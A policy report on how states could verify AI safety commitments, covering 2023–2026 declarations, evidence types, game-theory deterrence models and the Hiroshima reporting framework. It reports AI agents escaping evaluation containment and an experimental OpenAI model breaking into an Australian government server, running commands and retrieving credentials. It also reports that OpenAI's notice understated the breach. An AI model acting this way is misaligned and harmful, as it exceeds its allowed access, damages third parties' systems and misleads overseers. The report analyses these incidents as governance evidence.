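# Verifying responsible AI practice between states: evidence, assurance and international agreements

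## What states promise about AI and what could be checked

Since 2023 governments have signed a series of joint statements about artificial intelligence, and many of their promises concern the conduct of private companies. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping an agreed rule. In AI agreements between states, it would let one government be confident that another government, and the developers subject to that government's laws, are keeping their commitments. No international body verifies AI commitments today. Politicians usually compare such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons.

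In this report, a principle is a general statement of how people should build or use AI, without a test of whether anyone meets it. Responsible practice is what a developer, an armed force or a government does to keep AI safe, secure and lawful, whatever it has promised. Evidence means records, test results, logs, inspections or technical proofs that bear on whether a claim is true. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which come mainly from a few companies in the United States and China.

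### The promises since 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Leaders from the United States, the European Union and China agreed there on a common approach to identifying and reducing AI risks, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*. In the resulting Bletchley Declaration, quoted in part in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), the governments said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI from deliberate misuse and unintended failures of control.

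At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 nations and the EU listed what an assessment of a frontier model might consider: its capabilities and limitations, its safeguards and their resistance to attack, its foreseeable misuses, and the setting in which people deploy it. The list was optional, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the statement as short on specifics. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced a broader and softer text. The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but gave no measure for any of these qualities. China was among the first 61 countries to sign. The United States and Britain did not sign, Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported, and Vice-President J.D. Vance warned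 at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

Verification became a serious part of these texts on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration on the margins of the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

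The published list of signatories has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* is therefore wrong to call Singapore the only Asian signatory. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives the correct number of countries, while the Greek outlet Infocom counted 22. The declaration remains open to others, but Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, which includes figures as late as 23 November, still gives 22 leaders and names no new signatories.

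The exact number of signatories matters less than which states did not sign: the United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that same week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, though American and Chinese officials had just pledged further talks with each other on AI safety. Stubb wants both powers to join eventually. Infocom reported that he told Politico he would personally prefer a new body modelled on the IAEA, but he left the institutional form open to avoid losing governments that are wary of the UN. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the signatories left binding commitments, technical thresholds, an agency and a testing regime for later negotiation.

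Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September declaration, it was signed by companies as well as governments. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Five of those six countries had also signed the September declaration. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* adds Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on NTV's list. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not on it either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted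 that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced.

### From a promise to a judgment

A recurring promise in these years is that developers will test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A government that wants to know whether others keep this promise has to trace it from principle to commitment, practice, evidence and finally a judgment of compliance, and the promise can fail at any step.

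The Bletchley governments affirmed the urgency of addressing frontier AI risks, a principle that is easy to accept and almost impossible to break, because a state could claim to honour it by doing almost anything. The scope is also unclear. The governments defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Before examining any company, a checker would have to decide whether "today" means November 2023, which would now cover a great many systems, or the date of the check, which would cover only the newest few.

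A commitment specifies who must do what. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to work with governments to test new frontier models before release, but the agreement does not specify which capabilities count as dangerous, how thorough the tests must be, or whether a bad result stops the release. The 2026 texts fill some of these gaps. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), citing the French presidency's communiqué, reports that the Paris Call's signatories want evaluators to concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. The September signatories want evaluators to have "sufficient access". Neither group has defined how much access is sufficient or what result would be too dangerous.

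A promise to test AI systems before release protects the public from untested products but does not cover the safety of the tests themselves, which its drafters may not have considered. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that act on their own through software tools) built by OpenAI escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its own systems under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A developer could therefore keep the promise and still let a model break into someone else's computers. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University makes the related point that a rating should cover the model as users will meet it, with its tools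 and permissions, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after each update. A test of the model without its tools is weak evidence for a claim about the product, especially after later updates.

Even if a developer did everything well, a foreign government that did not watch needs evidence, such as a dated report, a record linking the results to the version that went on sale, and an account from someone outside the company of what they could and could not examine. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. That would help a good deal in establishing whether a test took place. It will probably help less in judging whether the results justified release, because a responsible developer keeps detailed findings about weapons or hacking confidential.

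The last step is judgment, in which someone compares the evidence with the rule and concludes that the developer kept it, that the developer broke it, or that nobody can tell. Companies now do much of this themselves. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models against its own "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cyber capability. A regulator can do it under national law, but between states it is an open question whether one jurisdiction would accept an evaluation carried out in another. Better evidence also does not make up for a vague commitment. If the rule contains no threshold, even an inspector with full access to the company has nothing to measure the results against.

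### Three kinds of claim

The testing promise is also ambiguous. A government that says its country tests dangerous models before release may be making a claim about its institutions, its companies' conduct, or particular machines and models. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

| What one state wants to know about another | Example | Evidence that bears on it | Who has to cooperate |
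|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have suitable laws and regulators? | A statute requires testing, and an agency has the staff to enforce it | Statutes, budgets, staffing, the record of penalties | The government; much of this is public |
| Do its developers follow their stated practices? | A company tested every frontier model by its published procedure | Internal records, interviews, outside evaluations | The company |
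| Does a particular system or computation obey a rule? | A data centre did not train a model above an agreed size | Tests of the model, records of what the chips ran | Whoever operates the machines |

Claims about institutions are the easiest to check, but also the easiest to overrate. Fusco's comparison of the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia found arrangements ranging from a voluntary federal process under a US executive order to binding duties under Californian and EU law. Anyone can read those texts, but they are evidence about companies only to the extent that somebody enforces them, and it is harder to learn whether a regulator has the people and the will to do so. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) argues that governance debates dwell on whether countries have adopted strategies or regulations, when the capacity to carry them out is equally important.

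A claim about a developer's conduct can be true but leave out some of its models. A developer may follow its procedure for every model the procedure covers while using another model internally that the procedure doesn't cover. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed the procedure will find nothing wrong.

Claims about a particular system depend on someone being able to establish the facts, even though they look the most solid because they concern a machine. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule was precise enough, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it did for 18 days.

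### Who checks whom

Governments make promises to each other about AI, and they oversee the companies whose behaviour those promises depend on. The companies hold nearly all the evidence. Independent evaluators, auditors and the AI security institutes that several governments have set up examine some of it. International bodies write standards and convene meetings. Most countries have no frontier developer but use foreign models in public services and critical infrastructure, so they need to check claims about those models and have little expertise to do so. This is why the September signatories also asked that countries in every region get access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

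A government has the most power to check a company under its own law, because it can demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments neglect this power. He told the news agency AWP, in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that negotiating a world agreement would take years, whereas the EU and the United States could hold the leading developers to account now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. His argument about speed has merit, and the EU and the United States have authority over most of the leading Western developers. But his proposal would be less useful to governments such as Kenya's or Singapore's, and it would not let the United States see what happens in Chinese laboratories.

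On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to share practices on AI security, testing and evaluation and to exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations, but these may be unnecessary between these two allies. Each government can more or less trust the other's results, so they mainly have to guard against errors, such as a weak test or an overlooked incident.

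A rival state cannot give the other side orders and has little reason to trust it. It must consider that the other side may have prepared evidence to mislead, shown inspectors one model while keeping a second elsewhere, or pressured the auditor. It must also expect the other side to suspect every inspector of spying. The same test result can therefore be enough to settle a question between Britain and Norway but worthless between the United States and China. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that countries do not trust one another at a time when advanced technology is an arena of strategic competition.

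### The United Nations bodies

The UN has two new AI bodies, neither of which carries out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research and reports to governments. Its 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and the UN. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The Panel's preliminary report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Panel issued a further brief, on safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch. It can at most give states a shared account of the risks, and it does not check whether they keep their promises.

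The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart, a recurring forum created by General Assembly resolution in which every member state has an equal seat. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the states that would have to agree to a verification system therefore have more pressing AI problems than checking other countries' frontier models, which is not the impression the September declaration gives.

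Five days after the declaration, Balakrishnan proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, as a model for setting technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. He suggested starting with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the General Assembly to open negotiations on such a convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the group's own declaration. The General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

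## Why evidence may matter more than shared principles

Governments will negotiate more texts about AI in 2027 with a limited number of diplomats and technical experts. Some researchers think governments should now spend less effort on agreeing values and more on giving one another evidence of what their developers and armed forces do. They argue that a rival can learn little from a signature on a statement of principles. This is a good argument where the two sides distrust each other, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

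### What a signature tells a rival

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed out that developers give up nothing by joining a code without clear, enforceable obligations, but joining can improve their reputation immediately. A careless developer therefore has as much reason to sign as a careful one, and outsiders cannot use the signature to tell them apart. Mittelstadt was writing about companies, but the reasoning applies equally to a state that does not expect anyone to check its compliance.

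Principles are also vague, and Mittelstadt thinks this is almost unavoidable because drafters need words that suit every country, industry and use of AI. They therefore settle on abstractions such as "fair" and "dignity". Philosophers call these essentially contested concepts, because reasonable people disagree about what they require. The disagreement becomes apparent only when somebody applies the concept to a case. Agreement on a principle also does not justify the rules derived from it, and each step from value to norm to technical requirement needs its own defence.

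*From What to How*, a 2019 review of AI ethics tools, compares principles from the EU, the OECD and Beijing. The EU principles include "explicability" and the OECD's include "transparency and explainability", while the Beijing principles place similar requirements under the heading "Be Ethical". The review describes an emerging consensus but calls it fragile, because nobody could guarantee that the different terms meant the same thing.

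By 2026 the United States and China were worried about many of the same dangers but handled them differently. A Chinese standards committee has published guidance that lists dangers including models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that their binding rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. No outside evaluator has a continuing right to work inside a Chinese laboratory during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such an evaluator, though American law does not require one either. Both governments could sign a principle that advanced models need effective oversight during development, and each could claim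 to comply already.

Without a test, nobody can identify a breach. So far, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's understanding on human control of military AI has the same problem, because neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

If a rival learns nothing from a statement of principles, it will probably interpret the statement according to its existing suspicions. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to work together to restrain the pace of AI development. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation, and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's initiative part of a cold-war playbook. Beijing may have misjudged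 the companies' motives, but the companies had offered no evidence to show that it had.

### Claims that someone can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group of researchers at companies, universities and non-profit bodies, offers the best-known alternative to principles. It proposes that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and arguments. Some of its examples are much easier to check than others. An auditor could investigate whether a company followed the data protocols it had specified, but would have little idea how to check a promise to act in line with society's interests.

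Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method from safety engineering that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers already use it in aviation, nuclear power and defence. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence might be that testers tried for two weeks and failed. The developer also needs an argument that the testers' failure makes success unlikely for real users, who may have more time or better tools. Writing the argument down lets a critic attack it even if the test results are accurate.

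Verification is meant to make trust proportionate to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues noted that passengers board aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions behind them, and that manufacturers' publicity about safety has little influence. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified and that verification alone does not make developers responsible. Governments and standards bodies still have to give developers a reason to behave well.

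Evidence is particularly important in a race. A developer that cannot tell whether its competitors are being careful has a reason to cut corners before they do. States have the same problem, and no higher authority enforces their agreements. They generally rely on reciprocity, so if one develops a forbidden weapon, others may follow. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

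"The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Rebecca Finlay said in a Partnership on AI (2026) announcement on 6 July 2026, during the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Finlay heads the Partnership, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations. She argues that the field lacks proof, meaning a verified, shared baseline of good practice. The Partnership is building an online Progress Hub where organisations document what they have done, and an annual report will assess the results. The public will get access in spring 2027. Because the organisations supply the entries themselves, the Hub will probably be more useful to companies comparing their practices than to a government that suspects a rival of lying.

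### A two-state example

According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Suppose two states, A and B, agree to this kind of restraint. Each can keep the agreement or cheat in secret. The numbers below show what each outcome is worth to A, then to B, if any cheating goes undetected.

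| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, A does better by cheating whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B reasons the same way, so they end up in an open race worth 1 to each, although both would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

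Suppose that B has a chance *d* of detecting A's cheating in time to respond, and that detection leads to the open race. If B is honest, cheating gives A 1 with probability *d* and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*d*. Restraint gives A 3, so it is better when 3 > 5 − 4*d*, which is when *d* is above one half. Monitoring can therefore deter A from cheating even if it misses almost half of all violations.

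A also has to decide whether to enter the agreement at all. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will comply. If A keeps its word and B's cheating would go unnoticed, the agreement is worth 3*p* to A, against 1 for the race, so A prefers the agreement when *p* is above one third. Monitoring lowers this threshold. If A has a 50 per cent chance of catching B in time, it will sometimes get back to the race instead of ending with nothing, and it prefers the agreement when *p* is above one fifth.

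The one-half threshold for detection after signature assumes that A is certain B will comply. If A has doubts, it may cheat as a precaution, and deterring it requires better monitoring. If each side has a 60 per cent chance of being caught cheating, A complies only if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply. At 75 per cent, A complies as long as it puts the chance of B complying at just over one fifth or more.

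A shared statement of principles changes almost none of this. If honest states and cheats are equally likely to sign, B's signature should not change A's belief about B's honesty. Suppose instead that an honest state would pass a certain inspection nine times in ten and a cheat three times in ten. If A starts with a 25 per cent belief that B is honest, a pass should raise it to 50 per cent, enough to make the agreement worth joining. The same pass would raise a 2 per cent belief to only about 6 per cent. This partly supports the view in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that verification is especially valuable where trust is still developing, though states that deeply distrust each other may need far more evidence than one inspection can provide.

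*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a study of competition between companies, sets out a general version of this game. It identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence in the other side, a higher value for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being cheated, a smaller gain from cheating and a worse outcome if everybody cheats. Evidence can affect all five, as well as the chance of detecting cheating.

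| Number in the example | Evidence that could change it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the other side complies | A record of accurate reports; test results that outsiders have reproduced | Joining pays above one third |
| Chance of timely detection | Inspections, computer logs, monitoring of data centres | Restraint pays above one half |
| 3, mutual restraint | Results showing that joint safety work reduces risk | At 4, both thresholds fall to one quarter |
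| 5, undetected cheating | Findings that a secret lead would be dangerous or brief | At 4, the detection needed falls to one third |
| 1, open race | Shared findings about accidents and loss of control | At 0.5, the detection needed falls to 44 per cent and the belief to one sixth |
| 0, being cheated | Proof that an honest state could restart quickly | At 0.5, the belief needed falls to one fifth |

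### What the example leaves out

What counts as timely can change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a similar game in which two countries pause frontier development, and includes the time a country has to respond to cheating. The follower begins six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start. But both countries keep adding compute, the chips and processing that AI development needs, so the follower needs only 8.6 months if it cheats after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

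Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. With the costs in Gan's main example, both countries are willing to continue for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that evidence can be good enough to deter cheating and still be too expensive. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not what inspectors might learn about a state's secrets.

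With Gan's payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection at the start is enough to deter the follower. This is lower than the 50 per cent in the simpler example because secret cheating brings a smaller gain. However, if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterrence works only on a government that makes roughly this calculation. A government that is desperate or underestimates the monitoring may still cheat, so a cautious rival will want a chance of detection much higher than 32 per cent.

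To deter cheating, the cheated country must also be willing to respond when it detects it. In the two-state example it is willing, because it prefers the race, worth 1, to doing nothing, worth 0. If the race looked worse than being cheated, it would do nothing, and the other country would know this in advance. When Gan used much higher risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader's threat to restart was not credible until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race more survivable.

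*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race to superintelligence, draws almost the opposite lesson from extreme danger. It argues that if a race could destroy both sides, a state would cheat only because it expected the other to cheat. Verification could then be far from perfect, since it would mainly be needed to establish some initial trust. In the example, if undetected cheating is worth 2 instead of 5, a state that trusts its rival has nothing to gain by cheating. Even without monitoring, restraint is then the better choice once the state puts the chance that its rival is honest above one half.

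The two arguments differ over where the danger comes from. If a single secret project endangers the country running it, that country has its own reason to hold back. If the danger comes mainly from two projects racing, one country may hope that the other will be too frightened to respond. Nobody knows which argument governments would believe. Amodei and the Chinese standards committee seem to worry about the danger from a single project, but a government that thinks its engineers are more careful than its rival's may still be tempted to run one in secret.

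Verification does not stop a state from openly leaving an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement's stability as depending on how much the first state to leave would improve its chance of winning the AI race. Perfect inspections would promptly alert the other states to the departure but would not remove that advantage.

Real compliance also involves more than a choice between two actions. A developer can do half of what it promised, or neglect safety without realising it, and the two sides may disagree about whether it broke the rule. However, modelling only a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because states that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust in small steps and retaliate later if one cheats.

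### Can evidence come first?

Critics can object that evidence means little without an agreed standard, as the vague promise to test models before release illustrates. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compared AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or a shared definition of a car. Five days later she asked for proof, which would also have to include a standard. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has made a similar point on behalf of an international network of such institutes, writing that evaluations need a clear objective, which is often to gather evidence about a claim. In those cases, someone has to state the claim before the evaluation starts.

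This objection is correct, so agreed wording still matters. But the wording that helps an inspector is a specific commitment, which is much narrower than a principle. For example, governments can agree how to report the theft of a model without first settling what "trustworthy" means. They can also improve such commitments by trying to apply them, since evaluators who disagree about a result often discover that they understood the rule differently.

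Principles have more practical value than their critics usually allow. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, distinguish two explanations of why people obey environmental rules: they fear the consequences, or they think obedience is appropriate. Combining the two improves compliance more than relying on either alone. Declared principles also give auditors a starting point where formal standards are missing, as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed for audits inside companies. A company that publishes a principle has at least conceded that others may judge it by that standard.

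Medicine offers the best evidence that principles can lead to binding rules. The research principles of the Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American reforms in the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Principles gave doctors a common language for recognising such abuses. But in medicine they work alongside licensing, ethics committees and malpractice law, and Mittelstadt found little comparable in AI. He cites a review of many studies of professional conduct, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

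Regular technical contact might also achieve more than principles or formal verification. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, advised the two governments to exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risk without treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. The advice is sensible where neither side gains from the other's mistakes, as with unreliable code. In the two-state example, such talks could raise each side's confidence in the other and correct its view of how dangerous a race would be. The talks would do little to detect a secret project, so they cannot replace verification where a state could gain by cheating.

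### High compliance with easy rules

Governments usually keep their treaties, often without much enforcement. In the 1990s, scholars known as the managerial school concluded that most violations came from ambiguous rules, weak administration or events outside a government's control. They recommended transparency, help with compliance and better ways of settling disputes. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states might comply so often only because they avoid treaties they would want to break.

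Downs and colleagues compared treaties to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They called a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries with 100 per cent tariffs, the threat of a two-period punishment can support a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts get deeper.

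The history of arms control gave Downs and colleagues some support. SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement of 1979, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both countries could comply with it while expanding their arsenals roughly as planned. The US–Soviet treaties at the end of the Cold War made much deeper cuts without formal enforcement, but Downs and colleagues doubted that they were a fair counterexample, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

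Their argument counts against careless use of evidence as well as against faith in principles. If the companies behind the Paris Call publish perfect records of testing for cyber and biological risks, this may show only that they promised what they were already doing. Anyone judging such a record has to estimate what the companies would have done without the agreement, because an inspector can't find that in a log.

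Downs and colleagues also doubted that transparency is enough when states gain from cheating. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. More evidence would have helped it detect violations but would not have removed the political obstacles to responding.

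Finally, negotiators may choose rules because they are easy to check, even if other rules matter more. SALT II illustrates this risk too, since governments could count large launchers more easily than the warheads inside them. Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by limiting the size of training runs while developers find other ways to make models more dangerous. Mittelstadt worries that people inside companies may similarly reduce a difficult ethical question to whatever they can compute.

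Oil tankers are a more encouraging example. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to catch, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them, and could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive. The rule that was easier to check worked because ballast water that never touches an oil tank does not become oily, and because officials could punish violations. Downs and colleagues therefore count the case as evidence for enforcement.

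The case for putting evidence ahead of shared principles therefore holds as advice about what to do next, mainly for rules that somebody would profit from breaking. The September 2026 signatories would gain more by defining "sufficient access" for evaluators than by adding another general term alongside "trustworthy". They would also have to decide how to respond when an evaluator reports a violation, and be willing to carry out that response.

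## Reports and incident alerts between governments

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to obtain about AI in another country, because nobody has to enter a data centre or hand over a model. The country's developers and government describe their own conduct to other governments, either on a regular schedule or after something has gone wrong. The weakness is that the reporting party decides what to include.

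### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 they added a reporting framework, which the OECD runs. Organisations that choose to take part fill in a standard template about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues for the framework from an industry perspective. It lists the topics the template covers: how each organisation identifies and reduces risks, tests its systems, monitors them in use, handles incidents, assigns responsibility and marks the origin of AI-generated content.

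Twenty organisations in seven countries reported in the first round. The OECD analysed their reports in 2025 and concluded that voluntary disclosures can become a collective body of evidence that policymakers and evaluators can compare and reuse. This conclusion is about the format, so a government still does not know from it whether the twenty organisations are careful, or what the developers that chose not to report are doing.

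A common template lets an official compare two developers' answers on the same topic, and a vague answer is easier to notice next to a specific one. But the article does not describe anyone checking the answers against the organisation's records. If a company writes that it investigates unusual behaviour by its models and informs anyone affected, a foreign government learns only that the company claims to have a procedure. It does not learn how many incidents there were, how long the company took to tell people, or whether staff follow the procedure when the news is embarrassing.

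The article compares the reports to the risk disclosures of large banks, which makes the reports look stronger than they are. A bank that misstates its risks may have to answer to its auditors, its supervisor and a court, whereas a company that gives a misleading answer under a voluntary framework mainly risks its reputation, and it can avoid even that by not taking part. The article also cites the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary standards became universal. However, a developer can ignore the Hiroshima template and still sell its models, while a network that ignores the internet's protocols cannot connect to the others. Every network therefore has a reason to follow the protocols, and any failure to do so is obvious.

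The article suggests extending the framework to chip manufacturers, computing providers and companies that build products on other firms' models, and adding material on AI agents and threats to model security. The incidents of 2026 make agents the more urgent addition. They also showed that an annual questionnaire is too slow for incident alerts, because a government needs to know within days if an agent has entered its computers.

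### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model could not find the figures where it first looked, so it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

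The transcript of the Australian Prime Minister's *Press conference* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in the United States.

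Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. On 1 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia, the two did not discuss the intrusion. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public.

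Services Australia checked that mailbox once a day, and its staff began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time.

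The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the intrusion to the email. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 of those days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed this part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

That explanation is less convincing because the email was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology for the intrusion and for its handling of it. According to the details IT-Online reproduces from this statement, the model did retrieve credentials. Victims need to know this quickly so that they can replace any credentials an intruder has seen.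 Australia therefore lost time to four weeks of checking that still got an important fact wrong.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which concerned Australia. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Announcing an unrepaired weakness invites others to use it, which is a good reason to delay publication, so the Slow Track can explain why OpenAI said nothing in public on 16 September. But a private warning to the website's owner carries little of that risk, so the Slow Track does not explain why OpenAI said nothing to Services Australia in August.

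### What an alert system has to settle

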